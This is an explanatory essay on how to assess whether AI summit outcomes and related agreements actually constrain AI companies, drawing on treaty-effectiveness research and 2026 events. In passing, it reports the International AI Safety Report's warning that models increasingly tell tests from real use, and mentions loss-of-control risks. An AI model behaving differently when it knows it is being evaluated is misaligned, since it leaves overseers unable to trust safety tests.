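# How to judge whether international AI summits produce rules that constrain AI companies

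## What AI summits produce and how it could reach a company

An AI summit is a meeting at which heads of government or their ministers discuss artificial intelligence and usually agree on a text. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit on AI safety in November 2023. In 2026, leaders held at least seven meetings with AI on the agenda, and the chief executives of AI companies spoke or signed at several.

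The companies discussed here develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse images, among many other things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. They are usually called labs for short, though they are commercial firms that sell products.

One reason for governments to meet about AI is that its dangers cross borders. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written on a mandate from the 2023 summit, sorts these dangers into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and, at worst, systems that people can no longer control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Another reason is that the industry is concentrated in very few countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,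 2026) cites a UN panel's figures that roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. Most other governments have little power over any lab through their own laws, and a summit is one of the few places where they can make requests.

### The meetings since 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, count 27 countries in attendance and describe its declaration as the first major international one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed at intervals of six months to a year. UN India noted that the New Delhi summit was the first in the global South.

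In 2026 AI also moved onto the agenda of broader international meetings. France invited lab executives to a working lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures that week. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed a Security Council meeting, and their requests included common standards and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Days later, the American and Chinese presidents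 agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

| Date and place | Who met | What came out | The companies' part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | 27 countries, labs, researchers | Declaration | Attended, did not sign |
| May 2024, Seoul | Governments and labs | Declaration, and a separate company pledge | Signed the pledge |
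| February 2025, Paris | Governments and labs | Declaration, without US or UK signatures | Attended, did not sign |
| February 2026, New Delhi | Governments and labs | Declaration | Attended, did not sign the declaration |
| June 2026, Évian | G7 leaders and partner countries | Nine declarations | Lunch with the leaders, did not sign |
| July 2026, Geneva | UN member states, companies, civil society | Discussion | Took part |
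| September 2026, New York | UN high-level week | Appeal for binding measures from leaders of over 20 countries | Two chief executives spoke |
| September 2026, Washington | Presidents Trump and Xi | Agreement on an incident channel | Did not sign |
| November 2026, Paris | Governments, labs, civil society | Paris Call, a joint declaration | Ten signed on the day |
| November 2026, Bridgetown | UN, Barbados and other governments | Call to Action | Microsoft's president spoke by video |

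### The United Nations track

The Geneva meeting was the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by resolution. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. Delegates came to discuss how to set rules, not to negotiate a treaty, GDN Online reported. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received during six months of consultations beforehand, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help to develop and use AI at home, while most other groups put safety first. Governments that mainly want access to AI seem unlikely to put much pressure on the labs that supply it.

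The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A companion body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence.

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own account, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), lists what he wants it to include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of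 advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies themselves must be held accountable, saying "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

So far this is a request, since a Secretary-General cannot legislate. As an immediate step, he asked states to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall under his successor.

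### Kinds of outcome, and soft and hard law

Summit outcomes include declarations, company pledges and treaties, which differ in how they can affect a lab. A declaration is a statement of shared views and intentions. Governments give up little by signing one, which helps explain why the United States and China both did so in 2023. In a company pledge, the lab itself makes a promise, as a group of companies did in Seoul with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A treaty is an agreement that states accept as binding under international law. Guterres has repeatedly asked for negotiations on a treaty about lethal autonomous weapons, but none of the meetings in the table produced a treaty about labs.

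Some outcomes are organisations that last beyond the meeting. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in the same period as the Bletchley summit, and in July 2026 in Shanghai 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Other outcomes are technical standards, which specify how to measure something so that, for example, two labs' tests for the same dangerous capability give comparable results. Leaders can also issue a mandate, in which they instruct ministers, a regulator or a UN body to draft rules, or promise to legislate at home. Guterres's framework would need such a mandate before anyone could write it.

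Lawyers sort such texts into hard law and soft law. Hard law, such as a treaty or statute, creates legal duties that a court or regulator may enforce. Soft law, such as a declaration or pledge, describes expected conduct without creating a legal duty. A signatory that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps lost business, but no legal penalty for the breach itself. An institution or a standard may be either, depending on the powers that governments attach to it.

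The distinction between hard and soft law is less firm than it sounds. A treaty binds the states that join it, and would normally affect a lab only once one of those states passed or applied a law of its own. Soft law can become binding if a legislature copies a pledge into a statute or a regulator makes a voluntary standard compulsory. Duties already set by statute can also be delayed. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note.

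### From a leaders' text to a lab

A summit agreement ordinarily affects a company through a government. After leaders agree on a text, a government with power over a lab passes a law, founds an agency or changes what it buys, and the lab changes its conduct in response. This process can fail because the government doesn't act or because the lab doesn't change its conduct when it does.

Britain only partly followed through after the Bletchley summit. The government that hosted it set up an institute to monitor the risks but, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, did not regulate the development of the most advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

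The United States matters more because so many of the labs are there. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence. A federal centre for AI standards also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. So the American government has acted, but its measures still depend on each company's consent.

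Labs can also sign a summit text themselves. This avoids the years that legislation takes, and it can reach a lab whose home government does not want to legislate. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the first signatories of the Paris Call, but not Google or the United States. But this approach reaches only the companies that choose to sign, and a company may sign because the text requires nothing new of it.

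Two leaders at Bridgetown suggested using the customer's power instead. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the Paris Call's principles. Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, wanted the right to cut off a lab's models in an emergency and said it "has to be a condition of the sale". Either idea would let a government press a lab based abroad, but only if the lab wanted the market enough, which is doubtful for a country the size of Barbados acting alone.

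### Safety frameworks

Much of what governments ask of AI companies concerns safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

The reasoning is if-then. A lab picks a threshold, such as a model being able to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and its staff test each new model against it. If the model crosses the threshold, or if testing cannot rule this out, the lab adds the safeguards that the framework prescribes or holds the model back. Several companies did something close to this in 2025, when they released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help.

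Unless the law requires otherwise, the lab chooses the thresholds in its safety framework, runs or commissions the tests, and can rewrite the framework. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices compulsory. They also warn that the tests have become harder to trust because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A summit text that requires every lab to keep a safety framework might therefore change a great deal or nothing, depending on what the framework has to contain and whether the labs would have written one anyway.

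### The question and the tests

The same doubt applies to every summit outcome. An outcome constrains a lab if the lab acts differently under it from how it would have acted without it. If the text merely records what labs already do or want, they can follow it to the letter and nothing changes; the outcome is then a ratification of preferences. The signing ceremony looks the same either way. These tests help to tell the two apart:

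- Effect: compare what the lab does under the rule with what it would have done without it.
- Obligation and coverage: read whether the text creates a duty or expresses a hope, and which labs and activities it reaches.
- Independence: find out whether the people who write the rule, pay for it and judge compliance depend on the labs.
- Verification: check whether anyone other than the lab can establish that it complied.
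- Enforcement: look for a cost that falls on a lab because it broke the rule.
- Compliance and durability: follow what the signatories did afterwards, and ask how easily a lab, or a government under pressure, could weaken or withdraw the rule.

Effect is the test that matters in itself. A rule can be binding and well enforced yet require only what every lab already does, and even a loosely worded pledge can occasionally change companies' behaviour. The other tests mostly help in judging whether an effect is likely and whether it will last.

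People who would accept all these tests still disagree about voluntary texts. Some regard them as a first step to law. Rival governments can agree on definitions and test methods long before they can agree on duties, and a lab that publishes a safety framework gives legislators something to copy. The jurisdictions now turning voluntary practices into legal requirements are evidence for this view. Others regard voluntary texts as a substitute for law, because a leader who has signed a declaration is under less pressure to legislate, and a lab can cite its signature against a proposed statute. Britain's record after Bletchley fits this view, as does the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth, reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

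The disagreement is over whether a voluntary text speeds up or delays legislation, and the order of events cannot settle that. A legislature that acts after a pledge might have acted without one, and a government that signs a declaration and then does nothing may never have meant to legislate. In the EU, the summits cannot have started the process, because the European Commission set out its plans for AI in a white paper in February 2020, more than three years before the leaders met at Bletchley Park.

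## Constraint: what a company does differently because of the rule

Constraint is the difference between what a lab does and what it would have done without the rule. Nobody can observe the second, so an assessor has to estimate it, and this estimate is called the no-agreement baseline. Compliance measures whether the lab's conduct matches the wording of the rule. Suppose every lab already gives outside testers 10 days with a new model before release, and a summit declaration then requires 10 days. Every lab complies, but the rule hasn't changed what any of them does. A rule can also constrain a lab that doesn't comply. If the declaration requires 30 days and a lab goes from 10 to 20 in response, it is in breach even though it has doubled its testing time.

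### Depth

The distinction matters because high compliance looks like good news. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted a group of scholars' finding that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it, but disputed what it implied. Those scholars attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and saw help and discussion as the remedy.

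Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both places and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

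Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some famous treaties were shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those they had begun. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

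The later START treaty cut strategic warheads by 40%, but that cut is measured against the conduct of a Soviet state that soon ceased to exist. Downs and colleagues remark that no one would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

Lacking a better method, they suggest estimating the baseline from either conduct at the time of signing or the trend in the years before. The two estimates can differ for AI labs, whose practices change within months. If labs had lengthened outside testing from 6 days to 8 and then to 10 in successive years, the baseline for the following year would be 10 days based on conduct at signing and 12 based on the trend.

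### Do agreements constrain, or only screen?

Depth is a property of the text, so it doesn't show whether signing changes the signatory. Signatories and non-signatories usually differed before anyone signed, so comparing the two groups doesn't by itself show this either.

Political scientists have debated this using data on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict the currency dealings that people and firms need for ordinary foreign payments. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) analysed yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of their records, and non-signatories in 76% of theirs. Beth Simmons had earlier controlled for measurable differences, such as economic growth and the use of IMF credit, and still found that signing made restrictions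 up to 27 percentage points less likely.

Von Stein looked at what governments did before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged this, as its staff usually urged governments to sign only after removing most restrictions. Comparing signatories with other governments could therefore mistake differences that existed before signing for effects of signing.

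To separate the treaty's effect from the signatories' prior willingness, von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict together. An ordinary regression gives the right answer if the unmeasured factors that incline a government to sign are unrelated to those that incline it to restrict. But if something unmeasured, such as a belief in open markets, makes governments both keener to sign and less inclined to restrict, the regression overstates the treaty's effect. Among signatories, she estimated the correlation between the two sets of factors at −0.53. After correcting for it, she found that signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in a country's first year without them and made almost no difference after that. Her explanation is that the article mainly screens out governments that do not mean it, because joining takes enough effort to put them off. Markets can therefore learn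 something true about a government from its signature, even though signing does not change the government much.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can do both. A government that fully meant to comply may later face a crisis in which restrictions look tempting, and because it has staked its reputation, it will try harder to avoid them than a government that never signed. Simmons and Hopkins also credited the treaty with improvements made before signature, because a government that improves its policy in order to sign has changed its conduct because of the treaty (anticipatory compliance). Von Stein had considered that reading and thought it unlikely, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, which is odd if governments were worried about their reputations.

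The statistical part of the reply was more damaging. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the correction for selection from von Stein's own model, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the drop from Simmons's original 27 therefore came from other choices, chiefly how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. They then matched 42 to 47 new signatories with non-signatories that had similar records on restrictions, trade and income. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

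That interval is wide, and matching can balance only factors that were measured. About two-thirds of the matched signatories also still had restrictions shortly before they signed, which left them more room to change than most. Von Stein may be right that the effect fades quickly, but both sides found some effect in the early period, and neither side's estimate is close to the raw gap of 50 points.

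There are too few labs for statistics of this kind, but it is easy to make the same mistake when comparing labs. If the labs that signed the Paris Call test their models more carefully next year than Google, which did not sign on the day, that may be because the more careful labs chose to sign. An assessor should look at what each lab was doing long before it signed. If a lab changed its practice shortly before signing, the assessor has to find out whether it was preparing for the agreement or would have changed anyway.

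Screening has some value of its own, since governments and customers want to know which labs are serious. But it works only if joining places some burden on a lab. A pledge that any lab can sign just by attending the summit doesn't screen labs or constrain them.

### A score for effectiveness

Helm and Sprinz (1999), who studied environmental treaties, turned the baseline into a number. Their method needs three quantities: what the parties actually did under the agreement, what they would have done without it, and the optimum, which is what they would have done under a perfect agreement. The score is

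score = (actual − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything a perfect agreement could have.

Suppose that without an agreement, labs would give outside testers 10 days with a model before release. Under the agreement they give 12, and the optimum is 30. The score is (12 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.10. If the assessor overlooks the testing that labs did before the agreement and sets the baseline at 0, the score becomes 12 / 30, or 0.40, and the agreement looks four times as effective although the labs have done the same thing. If testing was already growing and would have reached 12 days without the agreement, the right score is 0.

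The optimum matters less for judging constraint. If it were 100 days, the score in the example would drop to about 0.02 but stay above zero as long as actual testing exceeded the baseline. Helm and Sprinz reject using the agreement's own target to avoid arguing about the optimum, because an easy target would then produce a high score. In the example, an agreement that required 12 days would score a perfect 1.

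The result then depends on the baseline, which Helm and Sprinz estimated by interviewing long-standing experts from different groups and averaging their answers. They admit that the quality of the interviews affects the results, but argue that any claim about what an agreement caused requires some view of what would have happened without it, so it is better to state that view openly.

Oran Young, another scholar of environmental agreements, criticized the method, and Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal answered him in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. In theory, though not in the interviews, Helm and Sprinz equate the baseline with a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party could do better by changing only its own conduct. Young objected that a situation can have several such outcomes, and that population, technology and the economy also affect what countries do.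 Hovi and colleagues largely conceded both points, adding that every theory in political science leaves something out. Young also objected that this baseline assumes no cooperation at all, so it is a worst case and makes the agreement look more effective than it is. They thought this too sweeping, because parties may still coordinate without a formal agreement, and an equilibrium can include such coordination.

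For AI, Young's worry about the worst case seems justified. Labs adopt some safety practices without any agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious reason to think well of his own influence, but if he is even partly right, an assessor who assumes that labs would do nothing without an agreement will overrate its effect.

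### Ozone and sulphur

Environmental treaties show how much the baseline can matter, because governments record emissions every year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Emissions fell a great deal, but most of the cuts came before countries ratified the treaty. Downs and colleagues class the protocol as shallow. They draw on James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded in 1994 that it wrote down cuts polluters were already prepared to make voluntarily and might be "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium". Scott Barrett also doubted, in the same year, that the protocol had brought much more benefit than countries would have obtained by each following its own interest.

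The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments and manufacturers knew that limits were coming. Some of the early cuts may have been the anticipatory compliance that Simmons and Hopkins describe. Verdicts from 1994 also cover only the protocol's first years. From 1990 its members replaced the original partial cut with a full phase-out, which went much further than the text these economists were judging. A shallow agreement can become a deep one, but it should not get credit for stricter limits before its members adopt them.

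The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 committed its members to cutting emissions of sulphur, a cause of acid rain, by 30%. Emissions in Eastern Europe fell significantly over the following decade, but Helm and Sprinz point out that the collapse of the region's heavily polluting industry might explain virtually the whole reduction. A country could meet its target because its factories had closed. Helm and Sprinz applied their score to two treaties on air pollution in Europe, using baselines from the expert interviews, and found that the treaties had positive effects but fell well short of the optimum.

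That result is only as reliable as the experts' judgment, and people who have worked on a treaty for years may be inclined to believe that it mattered. But *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, also concludes that environmental agreements make a difference, after comparing the findings of two large research projects. Young is the critic of the score and Underdal is one of its defenders, so their agreement makes this conclusion somewhat more credible. We therefore can't assume that international agreements in general only record what the parties wanted. Some do, but a fall in emissions does not show which ones.

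### The argument from company support

Many people skip estimating a baseline for AI rules and assume that any rule the labs support must not constrain them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics quickly complained of virtue signalling and regulatory capture, and asked why the industry wanted the government to stop work that it could stop itself.

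In its general form the argument runs as follows:

1. A lab supports a rule only if it expects to be better off with the rule than without it.
2. If a lab is better off with a rule, it would do what the rule requires even if the rule did not exist.
3. If it would do so anyway, the rule does not change its conduct.
4. A rule that does not change a lab's conduct does not constrain it.
5. Therefore a rule that the labs support cannot constrain them.

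The third and fourth steps follow from the definition of constraint. The first step is roughly true if "better off" includes reputation and conscience as well as profit, although a lab may praise a rule that it expects never to take effect. The second step is false. In at least three common situations, a lab can support a rule without being willing to follow it alone.

**Each lab would hold back if its rivals did.** Two hypothetical labs must each decide whether to hold back a risky model or race to release it. These invented numbers show how good each outcome is for one lab. The other lab's numbers are the same with the roles swapped.

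| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab expects its rival to race, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it races. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2. If a rule makes each confident that the other will hold back, both hold back and get 4. The rule changes what both labs do, and both have good reason to support it.

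In this version confidence is enough, because neither lab wants to race if the other holds back. If the 3 becomes a 5, a lab does best by racing while its rival waits. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both labs still support the rule, since they prefer 4 each to 2 each, but each would like to cheat. The rule works only if breaking it lowers a lab's payoff by more than the 1 point it gains by cheating.

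The penalty for breaking an agreement has to increase with how much the agreement changes what states do, as Downs and colleagues show with a model of two states that cut tariffs. A 5% cut holds if each state answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. The largest cut that any threat of retaliation can sustain is about 37%, and it requires a threat of permanent retaliation.

Many people at the labs describe their position this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the industry may have to pace development, and an OpenAI researcher who thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh's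 *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). A Fudan University account of one pause proposal gives the usual reason for not acting alone: a lab that stopped by itself would fall behind without making the world much safer.

Such statements are easy to make, even for a lab that does not want to slow down. Anthropic has said that a pause would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think this was a genuine call, and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Better evidence would be a lab's support for specific checks and penalties that apply to itself as well as its rivals.

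**The rule burdens rivals more.** Suppose a rule requires 15 days of outside testing, and one lab already does 14 days while its rival does three. The first lab must add one day and the rival 12, so the first lab may support the rule because it delays the rival more. The rule still constrains both labs. If the first lab already did 15 days, the rule would constrain only the rival.

In his essays, Amodei backs three American bills that may be an example. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents them as part of the case for slowing China by means other than racing. Such measures would mainly burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They could constrain those companies a great deal, but Anthropic's support for them would not be evidence of whether it accepts limits on itself. Whether this kind of constraint serves the public is a separate question from whether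 it exists.

**The rule prevents a stricter one.** The labs in the earlier example would test for 10 days if left alone, and they test for 12 after signing a pledge. If, without the pledge, legislators would have passed a law requiring 20 days, then the pledge reduced testing by eight days. Comparing 12 with 10 would wrongly suggest that the pledge added two days, because the true baseline was 20.

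Usually nobody knows whether the law would have passed. If its probability of passing without the pledge was *p*, the expected amount of testing without the pledge is 10 + 10*p* days. If the pledge removes any chance of the law, it increases expected testing only when *p* is below 0.2. A modest pledge can therefore reduce expected testing even when the law was unlikely to pass. But a lab that overestimates the chance of legislation may accept a real constraint to prevent a law that was never going to pass.

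One sign of this motive is a demand that the weaker rule replace stricter ones. In the United States, this is usually a demand for pre-emption, a clause in a federal law that stops states from legislating. Amodei opposes broad pre-emption. In passages Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei says that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm. The essay is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic supports federal rules to escape tougher ones, but a company's lobbying on the actual wording of a bill would be stronger evidence.

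A lab's support therefore shows that it prefers the rule to the alternative it expects, but not how it would have behaved without the rule, which is what the assessor needs to know. Support can still be a warning, because empty rules are the easiest to support. If a lab praises a text that requires only what it already does, lets outsiders check nothing and leaves its rivals free, the text probably just ratifies what the lab already preferred. Support that depends on every company being bound and checked fits better with a lab that wants to hold back but would lose too much by doing so alone.

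### Restraint without an agreement

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is a difficult case for any baseline. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees towards safety work. No agreement required the delay, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

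If a summit in October had adopted a rule demanding exactly this delay, Anthropic would have complied in full, and many people would have hailed the first international rule to hold up the training of a leading model. But if Anthropic would have waited anyway, the rule would have had no effect on the company. A similar mistake is possible with a real text, the Paris Call, which Anthropic signed earlier in November. Someone who carelessly compared the company's behavior before and after signing might credit that declaration with the delay.

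The episode also suggests that a lab without rules won't always go as fast as it can. Anthropic had already temporarily changed its pace by early September, and Altman said that a security breach in the summer had forced OpenAI to pause training. The baseline has to include whatever restraint each lab would accept alone, which varies. A rule requiring an eight-week wait adds two weeks for a lab that would have waited six anyway, and all eight for a lab that would not have waited.

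The baseline can also change. A lab that waits voluntarily this winter may decide next year that it can no longer do so, and a rule that added nothing when the lab signed it would then begin to constrain it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point about Anthropic's earlier changes of pace. He called them a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

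It is also unclear how much possible future rules influenced the decision. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes in the same essay. If the company acted partly because it expects such a law, or hopes to make one more likely, some of the delay is compliance with a law that does not yet exist.

Even the six-week delay is uncertain. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a pretense, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Neither offered evidence about the company's schedule. If the first commenter is right, pretraining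 would not have started in November anyway, and the pause delayed it by less than six weeks or not at all.

Suppose, though, that the full six weeks are real. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median result was only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which may affect how it judges small steps, but the reason for the low figure is plausible: Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research.

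A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it affects the research itself. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a new frontier model before using it to develop others. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept to this throughout the coming acceleration of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

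These figures are model outputs about events that have not happened, so the exact number of days is not reliable. They do show why an assessor has to decide what to measure before setting a baseline. Anthropic's restraint comes to six weeks when measured by the start of pretraining, with Amodei's word as the evidence, but a forecast puts it at a few days when measured by the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

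## Obligation and coverage: whom a summit text binds, and to what

On the day leaders sign an agreement, there is little evidence about what labs do, so it is hard to estimate what they would have done without it. The text is usually public by then. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether labs will change their behavior, but a text that contains nothing for labs to do, either directly or through a government, is unlikely to constrain them.

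### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international relations and law have a standard vocabulary for this kind of reading. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues set it out in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), where legalization means, roughly, how far an international arrangement resembles law. They describe it along three dimensions:

- Obligation: whether a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that the general rules of international law apply to a breach.
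- Precision: how clearly the rule defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation: how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court or agency, to apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

Each is a matter of degree. Delegation, for example, is low in a forum where members only bargain with one another, moderate in a body that gathers information, monitors members and offers non-binding arbitration, and highest in a court with strong powers.

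A text can be high on one dimension and low on another. A treaty may bind its members to principles so vague that almost any conduct fits them, while a technical standard may be exact but voluntary. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that a precise rule may even go with low delegation, presumably because it leaves the third party less to decide. Knowing that a text is binding therefore doesn't tell us how precise it is or how much it delegates.

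A rule can score high on all three and still constrain no one, because it may require only what labs already do.

### How to read a clause

A reader can use the three dimensions as a procedure for reading a single sentence. The reader should first check what kind of document the sentence comes from, since "shall" creates a legal duty in a treaty but not in a declaration.

1. Find who has to act. "Each lab shall test" and "governments welcome testing" are both about testing, but only the first asks a lab to do anything.
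2. Grade the verb. "Shall" is the strongest. "Commit to" is a promise, with legal force only if the document has it. "Recognise" and "affirm" express a view, and "explore" can be satisfied by a meeting.
3. Mark the qualifiers. Phrases such as "where appropriate" or "as far as possible" usually let whoever has the duty decide when it applies.
4. Look for a number and a date, without which it is hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.
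5. Look for a named judge, meaning someone other than the lab who decides whether it complied.

The Bletchley Declaration says that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", a phrase Bengio and colleagues quote. This is a description and imposes no obligation, so it would be unfair to judge the declaration by it. The declaration comes closer to a demand where the governments affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through safety testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures.

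That sentence does, in effect, name labs and something they should do. But the governments only affirm the responsibility, and the labs did not sign. There is no minimum amount of testing, no deadline and nobody to decide whether a lab has tested enough. A lab could run a few tests of its own choosing and reasonably claim to have met its responsibility.

For comparison, the table also includes grades for three articles of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe (2024). The Council is an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights and democracy, and is separate from the European Union.

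| Provision | Who has to act | Verb | Qualifiers | Number or date | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, developers' responsibility | Labs, in the governments' view | "affirm" | "appropriate" | None | None |
| Convention, Article 8, transparency | Each state that joins | "shall adopt or maintain" measures | "adequate", "tailored" | None | An oversight body that the state chooses |
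| Convention, Article 24, reporting | Each state that joins | "shall provide" a report | None | Within two years of joining, then periodically | An oversight body that the state chooses, though the other members also receive the report |
| Convention, Article 25, sharing information | Each state that joins | "shall" exchange information | "as appropriate" | None | An oversight body that the state chooses |

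The convention's most precise article covers only reporting, and the wording on the conduct of AI developers and users is much looser. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters chose the phrase "adopt or maintain" so that a state could comply either by adopting new measures or by applying ones it already had. A government whose laws are already adequate can therefore join and comply fully without changing them.

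Delegation is weak between states and somewhat stronger within them. Each member has to give an independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home. If two members disagree about what the treaty requires, no court automatically has jurisdiction, so they have to negotiate or use another peaceful means that both accept.

### A binding treaty and the companies it might reach

The convention is the most useful case for distinguishing whether a text is binding from whom it covers. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. No AI summit produced it, but its drafters drew on the Bletchley Declaration and other leaders' statements. It binds the states that ratify it. Whether it affects an AI lab depends on Article 3, which treats public and private activity differently.

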